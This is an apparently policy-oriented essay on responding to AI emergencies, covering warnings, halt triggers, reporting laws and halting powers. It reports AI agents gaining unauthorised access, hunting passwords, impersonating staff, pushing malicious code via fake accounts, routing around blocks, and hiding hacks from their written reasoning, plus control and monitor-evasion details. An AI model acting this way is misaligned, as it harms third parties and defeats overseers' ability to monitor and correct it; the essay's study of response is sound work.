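In April 2026, officials had a chance to act on a model's abilities before an attack. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos may have prompted that month's urgent meeting between US officials and bank chiefs. If so, the useful fact was that a model could now do hacking work that had previously taken skilled people. Those at the meeting did not need attribution, because there had been no attack.

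This kind of warning leaves time for slow work, such as repairing old software, but bank chiefs could not learn from it which bank an attacker would choose, or when. It was therefore a poor guide to how much disruption they should accept. If no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether the preparations prevented it or the danger was smaller than it looked.

Anthropic itself did not know everything Mythos was doing that month. In April it disclosed that a copy in internal use had gained unauthorised access. According to Booth, the company realised this after the model emailed one of its researchers. Officials who relied on Anthropic for news of the model's behaviour would not have found out any sooner.

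In June the US government was again concerned about what a model could do, but it responded much more forcefully, by restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A meeting with banks does little harm if a warning proves exaggerated, but the June order cut off every user of both models.

### Which facts led to action

Decision-makers acted fastest when they knew simple facts about a present danger. Hugging Face acted because an intruder was in its systems, and OpenAI began its September pause because a model had reached the internet. Neither company knew the full cause. In the June dispute, the government acted within hours on the basis of a demonstration of what a model could do, although nobody had reported an attack.

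The Hugging Face intrusion had been over for ten days by the time the White House was monitoring the incident. An urgent order could therefore stop less than it could in June, when the public could still use the models in question. This may be why the immediate response was milder than in June, even though the Hugging Face incident had a real victim and the June one did not. The remaining danger was that the agents might have left damage elsewhere, and only OpenAI's records could quickly show whether they had.

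The delays had different causes. Philadelphia's police and the Australian authorities lacked facts that a developer could have given them in a phone call. Hugging Face did not know the source of the attack, which OpenAI had not yet worked out. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had the essential fact and judged that it did not justify stopping. Faster reporting would have helped in the first two cases, but in the third, staff needed a rule for responding to a warning.

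Nobody in the public accounts describes using a plan written in advance for an AI emergency. Hugging Face followed ordinary security practice, which worked because the attack closely resembled a human break-in. It had to improvise when the commercial models refused to help. OpenAI had staff on call in June and an automatic shutdown in September, but these were at most parts of a plan. Companies rarely publish their internal plans, so some may have used one without saying so.

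OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the closest thing to a tested trigger in these cases. The public knows about the alerts that preceded serious incidents, but not how many other alerts were false. If OpenAI published the number of alerts, the number of pauses and the time each pause took, other companies could judge whether 30 minutes is the right limit and how much unnecessary stopping it causes.

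## Which findings about AI behaviour would change a decision

OpenAI's 30-minute rule specifies when staff must stop a model, but someone would still have to decide how much else to stop, what to believe and when to let the model run again. Players in the crisis exercises wanted to know how dangerous the AI was and how to check what they heard about it. An AI expert could answer some of their questions from research published in 2025 and 2026, though not always within a day.

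### Why the system acted

When an AI system does something harmful, a person may have asked for it, a mistake in the setup may have made it possible, or the system may have pursued an aim that nobody gave it. Responders can close a malicious user's account or correct a faulty setup. If the model tends to cause harm without anyone asking, they may need to stop every copy of it.

An expert can often check within hours whether a model was instructed to do something, because developers usually keep the text that people gave a model running on their servers. Officials should ask for the exact words of the instruction, because the answer may not be a simple yes or no. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) describes an experiment in which the research firm Trajectory Labs told agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and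 never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the real website of the research institute Epoch AI for administrators' passwords and test records, and some posed as Epoch staff. Nobody had told them to attack a website, but no honest method could have completed the task.

Engineers can also check quickly whether a system had access it shouldn't have had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers hacking tests in which Claude broke into real systems through a connection that a setup mistake had left open. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Closing such a connection prevents further harm through it, whatever the model's motive.

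The motive takes much longer to establish. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July and published its study of the models' behaviour almost six weeks later, on 9 September. Between those dates, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a security failure and partly to two faults in the models' own behaviour: motivated reasoning, or finding excuses for what they were inclined to do anyway, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

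A second case took even longer to explain. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in hacking tests, this time with internet access that the institute had given it on purpose. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic published its study of the causes more than eleven weeks after the institute's report. Companies and institutes may reach a working answer before they publish one, but officials should not make their first decisions depend on it.

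### Whether other copies share the fault

All copies of an AI model run on the same weights, so a tendency that one copy acquired in training is present in the rest. A bank that catches one employee stealing, by contrast, learns little about its other staff.

The copies still won't all behave alike, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and each copy has its own instructions and tools. Even a change of name can affect behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A copy working in a hospital might therefore never show a fault that appears every day in a copy working for a bank.

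How often a fault appears determines whether testers can find it in an afternoon. If it appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, testers need roughly 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the British institute's 43 runs. At that rate, testers would need about 14 runs. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs, but people who used the model a million times under the same conditions could expect to see the fault about 43 times.

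Neither rate would apply directly to a public model, because the tested models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking and many of the 141,006 runs may never have given Claude a chance to reach a real system. A few runs without a fault are therefore good evidence that the fault is not common under the same conditions, but poor evidence that a model is safe elsewhere.

An early count of incidents can also be too low, even if it is reported honestly. In July, an official would have heard that there were three incidents, because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of test records. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in those records. The company then searched about 481 million records, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others as serious.

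Copies can also pass methods to each other. The Gemini agents used a store of software packages to exchange messages. One agent described how to get past the restrictions on a deliberately weakened version of Epoch's site, and another used the description to obtain credentials. When responders catch one agent, others may already have learned its methods. Responders should therefore pause all the agents that could communicate with it, not only the one they caught, then check whether other copies with similar access have behaved in the same way.

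Replacing the model with another version does not reliably stop misconduct. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the British institute saw similar misconduct in the later Mythos 5. Both Anthropic and the institute found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum they disagreed about whether training had improved the models or the models had detected the test. If the models had detected the test, the improvement might disappear in real use.

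### Whether to believe the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) proposed reading it to catch reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. The company's agents had been finding more complex shortcuts that were harder to detect. During an emergency, investigators could read the reasoning within minutes, and they might be tempted to treat it as proof that a model had or had not misbehaved.

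Google has shown how training can spoil this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. By the end, terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions had risen by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

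In a similar run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably made it stop. This was one small run and not part of any released model, so the percentages are a poor guide to other models, but a model that loses points for admitting something can learn to stop admitting it.

Officials should therefore not order a developer to train away the visible warning sign. Suppose a minister reads that a model wrote "I will hide this from the users" and demands that it never write that again. The developer could comply with a model that hides the same act but leaves no written sign of it. The minister could instead order the developer to restrict what the model can do and preserve its reasoning for investigators. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organisation,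 argues that training should put as little pressure as possible on a model's reasoning. His team's reinforcement learning rewarded only the model's actions, although an earlier training stage had put some pressure on its reasoning.

A developer might have made this mistake without knowing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected 8% of Anthropic's training environments. Redwood thinks checking 100 random samples of what the scoring system received would probably have revealed it. If 8% of the samples had contained the error, the chance of all 100 missing it would have been about one in 4,000. An outside expert with access could perhaps do such a check in a day, and officials could then judge how much weight to give the model's reasoning.

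At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. A written plan to deceive someone is therefore a good reason to stop a model and investigate, but an innocent explanation is a much weaker reason to let it continue, and may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behaviour. Investigators should start with network and server records that the model could not alter.

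### Whether the repair has worked

Blocking the route an agent used is the quickest repair, but the agent may look for another. When Trajectory Labs moved its experiment to a local copy of Epoch's website, some of the Gemini agents noticed, looked up the real site's address and reconnected to it. The researchers blocked that address, and the agents switched to another address. A filter then stopped direct connections, but one agent read the site through an outside web-reading service.

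OpenAI had the same problem in July, when its agents rebuilt a message channel that staff had removed. After blocking one route, responders should ask whether the agent can still reach its goal by another. They can start testing this within hours. If they can't find out in time, cutting off internet access entirely is safer than blocking addresses one at a time.

Changing the model's behaviour is slower and harder to check. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI had behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%.

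Training a model on cases like those in a test could make it look better behaved overall than it is. Such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. The developer could lose its way of detecting the fault while most of the fault remained. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail after this training, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

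Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas than by putting the model in the dilemmas. Training on advice achieved a similar improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, although the experiments used only one company's models, mostly smaller ones. Seven months later, Lindsey, who works at the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An official therefore has no reason to assume that a hurried repair will carry over to new situations.

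A repaired model therefore needs a different test from the one it failed. If it had tried to blackmail an engineer, testers could check whether it now falsifies a safety report or misuses a password. Anthropic describes automated tools, such as Petri, that measure common failures including deception. These could provide a second result without months of work. The number of runs would still matter because, by the same arithmetic as before, a model that doesn't fail in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

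The model may also recognise the new test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model in training often correctly identified tests of its alignment. OpenAI calls reasoning about monitoring or grading "metagaming" and warns that such reasoning may not remain visible in the chain of thought. A realistic test by outsiders can reduce this problem but not remove it. If the model passes, it could return first to work where mistakes are easy to reverse, without access to the systems it had attacked.

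A second tester is useful even without a repair. In October, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. In Trajectory's experiment, described in November, the same model attacked a website. The results don't contradict each other because the tests measured different things, but an official who had seen only Google's result could easily have expected better behaviour.

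### What a halt would stop

A halt works best on a hosted model, one that runs on computers its developer or a cloud company controls. An agent using a hosted model needs a reply from those computers to choose each step, so it can't continue with that model if the company refuses its requests. Every company that provides the model has to refuse, or the agent may continue through another provider.

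Officials would need to decide quickly because agents work quickly. In one three-hour period, the Gemini agents sent 36,411 requests to an interface the researchers had set up, or about 200 a minute. If officials spent ten minutes debating a halt, agents working at that rate would send another 2,000 requests. Even after a halt, ordinary programs the agents had started would keep running and stolen passwords would still work, so responders would need to stop those programs and replace the passwords separately.

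A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so no outside company can refuse the user's requests. When Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, the model's maker could not have switched that copy off. This helps defenders, but it would help attackers just as much. An official with the legal power to order a halt could stop a platform from offering further downloads and ask cloud companies to shut down copies on their machines. Private copies would keep running, so the first priority would be protecting the likely targets.

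Responders may not know which kind of model they are facing. Besides asking developers to search their records, they could try briefly halting a model. If its developer refused requests for two minutes and the attack stopped during that time, the attacker would probably be relying on that model. If the attack continued, responders would have learned less, because programs the agents had already started could be carrying it out. Before trying this, responders would have to check that two minutes without the model would not endanger anyone. The pause might also alert a human attacker.

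### AI advisers in the crisis room

Officials with many questions and few experts will probably put some of those questions to an AI model. Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating how often it gave a wrong answer instead of, for example, saying it didn't know.

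A rate of 59%, for example, would mean that a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two advisers each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of its answers. If the second answers only 4% of them wrongly, it gives about two, or 3% of its answers. Officials can't tell which answers are wrong, so the second adviser would be much safer to use, even though both know the same amount.

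The test covers factual questions, but advice in a crisis also requires judgement. Some of the Gemini agents that were told never to give up posed as Epoch's staff when they could not find an answer, so a crisis team should avoid telling its AI adviser to do whatever it takes to find one. The team should also choose an adviser unrelated to the model under investigation, since a copy of that model could have the same fault.

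AI models are more useful for sorting records than for deciding what to do. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that its first scan had flagged, too many for any team of people to read in a few weeks. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and the company also planned an independent review by METR. In a crisis, staff could ask an AI adviser to show the log entry behind each claim, so that a person can check the few claims on which a decision depends.

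### Rating the findings

The table rates each finding by how directly it bears on a decision, how strong the evidence is and whether it can be stated in one sentence. The ratings are judgements, and an unusual emergency could change them.

| Finding | Bearing on a choice | Strength of the evidence | Fits in a sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt can stop hosted models but not private downloads | Direct | Strong, because it follows from where the model runs | Yes |
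| Other copies may share the fault | Direct | Strong on the shared weights, weak on how often the fault will appear | Yes |
| An agent may find a way around a repair | Direct | Moderate, from two companies' models | Yes |
| A repaired model needs a different test | Direct when deciding on a restart | Moderate, from one company's experiments | Yes |
| Training can hide a warning sign | Direct if someone proposes retraining | Moderate, from one small run with a comparison | Yes |
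| Some AI advisers guess far more than others | Indirect | Moderate, from one firm's factual test | Yes |
| The model had a particular motive | Usually indirect | Weak on the first day | Rarely |

The evidence for retesting is weaker than the evidence about halting, but officials can act on it with little risk. A second test takes some time, but it could prevent another attack if the repair has failed. Hiding a warning sign could do lasting damage, so it also makes sense to avoid that even before anyone repeats Google's experiment on a larger model.

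### Questions that can wait

Answers to some of the most important questions in AI alignment would not help anyone choose a response in the first hour of an emergency. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) asks how developers could train an AI not to go rogue even when it has a real chance of succeeding. An answer could prevent emergencies, but it would be little help to a minister facing a model that is already trained and running on thousands of machines.

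Forecasts about future models matter for deciding how fast to develop AI, but they don't help officials decide whether to disconnect a data centre during an emergency. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), for example, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about later ones. His view of current models doesn't help with that decision either, because a model that is usually well behaved can still cause an emergency.

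Researchers may also want to know whether a model sought a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. OpenAI notes that metagaming can be hard to classify this way. If the model is breaking into computers, officials will cut off its access either way, so the answer matters only once someone has to decide how to train the next model.

A complete explanation of how the model works internally would take too long. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from reverse-engineering models towards more practical problems. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has also moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity while it runs. If these tools become reliable, investigators in an emergency might be able to detect an intention to deceive without waiting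 weeks for a study of the model's motives.

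## What existing emergency plans tell people to do

Several findings about AI behaviour can each be stated in a sentence, but a tired official would also need to know when to act, whom to call and what order to give. Governments, standards bodies and research institutes have published plans and laws that cover some of this. Most set out what organisations should prepare beforehand, and very few could guide someone through the first hour of an emergency.

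### What starts a plan

Loss of control is hard to turn into a trigger. In a playbook for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide such events into three grades:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

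One paper rates 12 scenarios from earlier research for severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, and uses economic damage to estimate both. A "deviation" causes less economic damage than the level at which US agencies treat an event as national.

These grades help researchers compare scenarios, but they make poor triggers for an emergency response. Like any threshold based on total damage, they are hard to apply on the first day, and responders need to act before the damage reaches extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between grades are inexact. An agent's persistence is easier to observe early. If an agent comes back by another route after responders block it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the responders have good reason to stop treating the event as a deviation.

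The definitions in use also differ widely. The definition in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this could include an ordinary chatbot error, so an agency that used it might declare an emergency every day. If an agency instead waited until nobody could see a way to regain control, it might never declare an emergency in time.

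China has done the most to fit AI into an existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into four phases: preparing for an incident, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards.

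Chinese officials already use these phases for floods and epidemics, so they would not have to learn a new system during an emergency. But they could know they are in the response phase and still not know how to stop a model that is copying itself. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that much of the technical work on emergencies remains to be done. China has a national emergency plan that mentions AI, and separate guidance for companies, so The Strategist gives it too much credit in calling it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

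Some triggers depend on what a model can do, so they can apply before anyone is hurt. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. A developer can use such lines to decide whether to release a model, but the lines are less useful in an emergency, when the model is already running and officials may not have time to test it.

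### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

Reporting laws have the most exact triggers. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
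- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Catastrophic means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

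Only the last can be reportable before any harm occurs. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

A developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Zhang and colleagues think this deadline would let the state respond rapidly, but it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights on Monday and the developer expects them to attack a hospital with it on Friday. Nobody has been hurt yet, so under this law the 24 hours have not started. The developer must also work out whom to tell, because the law specifies only an "appropriate" authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

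New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. Each large developer must also give the state a main, second and third contact. On the first night of an emergency, these names may be more useful to an official than anything else in the three sets of rules.

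The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they are meeting a binding duty to report serious incidents. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also covers suspected cases and the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the deadline starts | Stolen weights, nobody hurt |
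|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | When the developer discovers the incident | No report required |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | When the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred | No report required |
| EU code | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved | Report within 5 days |

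California and New York ask for little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A first report under the EU code must also include what the developer has done and what it recommends the authorities do. This first report is close to what an official would need, because it includes a proposed action and the full analysis of the cause can come later.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that developers may leave gaps in the first report if they record them, and that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Both rules should encourage early reports. But act legal also notices that the Commission's form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last. An official with three versions on the desk could easily act on the wrong one.

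Even two days is too long for an emergency that unfolds within hours. In California and New York, officials must review the reports they receive, but neither law sets out what they should do next. The Future Society writes that "reporting is not response". The laws will probably help the people writing the next set of rules more than anyone trying to stop an attack.

### How many alarms justify a halt

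A trigger also has to specify how much evidence is enough. In an invented case, halting a model does 1 unit of harm and, if the danger is real, prevents 50 units. Halting is then worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real is above 1/50, or 2%.

An alarm alone does not always justify halting the model, because most alarms can be false when real dangers are rare. Suppose that one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real danger, and that the alarm goes off for 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless events. Among 100,000 events, it would go off for 90 of the 100 real dangers and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless events. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 90 in 5,085, or 1.8%, which is too low to justify a halt.

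A second alarm of the same quality changes the answer if it is independent of the first. Both alarms go off for 81 of the real dangers and about 250 of the harmless events, so the probability of danger when both go off is about 24%. The table shows the total loss over the 100,000 events under each of three possible rules.

| Rule | Halts | Real dangers missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
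| Halt after one alarm | 5,085 | 10 | 5,585 |
| Halt only after two alarms | 331 | 19 | 1,281 |

Halting after every alarm is worse than never halting. Compared with halting after every alarm, waiting for the second alarm misses nine more real dangers but avoids more than 4,700 unnecessary halts.

This depends on the alarms being independent. If both use the same server log, a single error in it could set off both, and the second would add little or nothing. A useful second alarm might come from another company's network records or a phone call from a victim. It must also arrive in time. Officials can't wait an hour for confirmation if the damage would be complete in ten minutes.

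The right number of alarms also depends on how much harm the response would do. Suppose officials want to prevent a loss of 50. Cutting one agent's internet connection might cause a loss of only 0.1, so it would be justified if the chance of danger were above 0.2%, and a single alarm is enough. Shutting down a region's power to stop an AI system might cause a loss of 40, so officials would need to be more than 80% sure of the danger. Three independent alarms of this quality would make them about 85% sure. A plan could therefore assign a mildly disruptive step to the first alarm and a more disruptive one to each further alarm.

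OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this pattern, because staff have a short time to check an alert before they take a step that affects few people outside the company. A government could not simply copy the rule for a model that hospitals use.

Nobody knows what share of events are real dangers, and whether to halt depends heavily on that share. If one event in 500 were real, a single alarm would mean a 3.5% chance of danger, which would justify the halt. Planners therefore need records of false alarms as much as records of disasters.

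### Who commands and what they do

In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation and containment. For example, they recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. These preparations are sensible, but the study assigns them to "governments" and "AI developers" rather than to particular posts, and it doesn't specify what an official should do first in an emergency or who would be in command.

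Apollo's playbook is also mostly about prevention. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and checking whether its failure could spread to other systems. If somebody kept a list of those tools and permissions, responders in an emergency would know at once which accounts to close.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closer to a sequence of orders. Responders first contain the AI system by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power it depends on. They then remove the threat before restoring anything, because a dormant copy could start up again. Containment has three classes, and the measures differ depending on whether the AI system is working against people or the failure is accidental.

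| Class | If the AI is working against people | If the failure is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no serious limits on infrastructure | Watch it more closely and isolate it | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve |
| 1, serious limits on infrastructure | Cut networks and computing power | Emergency shutdown orders and separation of national networks |
| 2, widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

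For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they leave safe limits. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. For an AI system that resists, people must authorise each step, and more severe steps need authorisation from a higher level of government. Each step must stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

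The two approaches conflict if officials don't know which kind of failure they are facing, and a model's motive is among the hardest things to establish on the first day. If officials mistake a hostile system for a faulty one, the circuit-breaker stops it, everything looks normal an hour later, and a quick reset restarts it. Officials could avoid this by stopping the system automatically but requiring a person to approve the restart. Bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for checks, as Gruetzemacher suggests, would serve the same purpose.

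Speed matters most just after an AI system escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. Class 0 measures, which affect no more than one data centre, may be enough then. But Gruetzemacher expects few emergencies to involve just two or three data centres. A system that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many, so the next decision could affect far more of them.

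The framework leaves detection and verification to others, although Class 2 requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. It also does not name the officials who would authorise each class. A government could name those officials quickly, but it would take much longer to build systems that detect and verify threats.

Security engineers have more practical documents. In January 2025 CISA, the US cyber agency, published the playbook that companies had tried out in one of its exercises. It sets out what AI companies and their customers should tell the agency about a cyber incident and what the agency will do with the information. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook gives CISA no command over any company. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has adapted the usual steps of a cyber response to attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions that hijack a model. A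 night-shift engineer could probably use either document. Both are better suited to cases where a person attacks an AI system than to cases where an AI system acts on its own.

In a November 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer considered three drastic last resorts against a rogue AI: electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI systems that would hunt it or crowd it out. He found none of them dependable, so governments should not treat them as a substitute for acting early.

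### Who may order a halt

The developer of a hosted model can halt it faster than anyone else and needs no new law to do so. The legal question arises if the developer refuses, can't be reached or doesn't believe there is danger.

In the United States, nobody clearly has a general power to order a halt. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order stopped two Anthropic models only indirectly, by limiting foreign nationals' access. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, found that the federal government's AI Action Plan left questions about authority unresolved. State law does not provide this power either. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* points out that SB 53 does not require a kill switch. An earlier Californian bill would have required one, but the governor vetoed it. New York bars large developers from operating a frontier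 model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but this does not help officials stop a dangerous model if its developer's statement is current.

The EU has the clearest written power over the models themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as the last of three powers that took effect on 2 August 2026, after the powers to demand information and to test the model. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

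The wording would let the Commission move faster than that order implies. The Commission may hold talks with the developer first but does not have to, and it needs an earlier evaluation only to request safety improvements. But Article 93 sets no deadline for the developer to comply, and Christoph notes that the unit overseeing the most capable models is small. The power therefore looks better suited to a dispute that lasts weeks than to an emergency on a Saturday night.

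Separate rules cover AI systems in high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives national authorities seven days after a report to take measures. The duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Britain has no law written for halting an AI model. Ministers could try using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting supplies of money, food or energy. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations could probably cover a data centre in Britain, but not one in the United States.

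Under rules from 2023, Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service offered to the public if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. This power is a penalty for breaking the rules and was not designed for accidents, though regulators have wide discretion. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict network communications in a region during a major public security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

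None of these powers reaches private copies of an open-weight model, or machines in a country that refuses to help. Gruetzemacher points out that stopping a system that has spread worldwide would take either international coordination or action that violates other countries' sovereignty. Most governments would depend on a foreign developer or government from the first hour, so their plan would mostly list whom to contact. The Strategist recommends that Australia set up lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States, and practise using them.

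### How quickly a plan goes out of date

A plan also has to suit the AI systems that exist when someone uses it. METR (2026) estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task if a model completes it half the time.

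If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so just before its first yearly review, a plan written today would have to cover models that can complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Task length would grow about 3.2 times between reviews held every six months, and about 1.8 times between reviews held every three months.

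Some instructions depend heavily on how much an AI system can do unsupervised. For example, a plan might let an agent that is behaving suspiciously keep running overnight so that investigators can watch it. That could be a reasonable risk if the agent gets stuck after an hour, but reckless if it can work for weeks. METR's tasks are largely about software, though, and a tenfold increase in task length does not make a system ten times as dangerous.

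California and New York both require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. China's guidelines for companies took about nine months to go from draft to final version. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows more than fivefold in that time.

A fixed threshold in a law can also become outdated. Both states define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the laws won't cover those models. California's legislators expected this and told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

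Some parts of a plan go out of date faster than others. Legal powers may stay the same for years, while a contact list needs updating whenever somebody changes jobs. Technical limits, such as how long an agent may run after an alarm, need the most frequent review. Planners could check these limits whenever a company releases a new frontier model. The EU code already calls for developers to set points at which they will test a model again, for example after a certain amount of training.

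### The case against detailed plans

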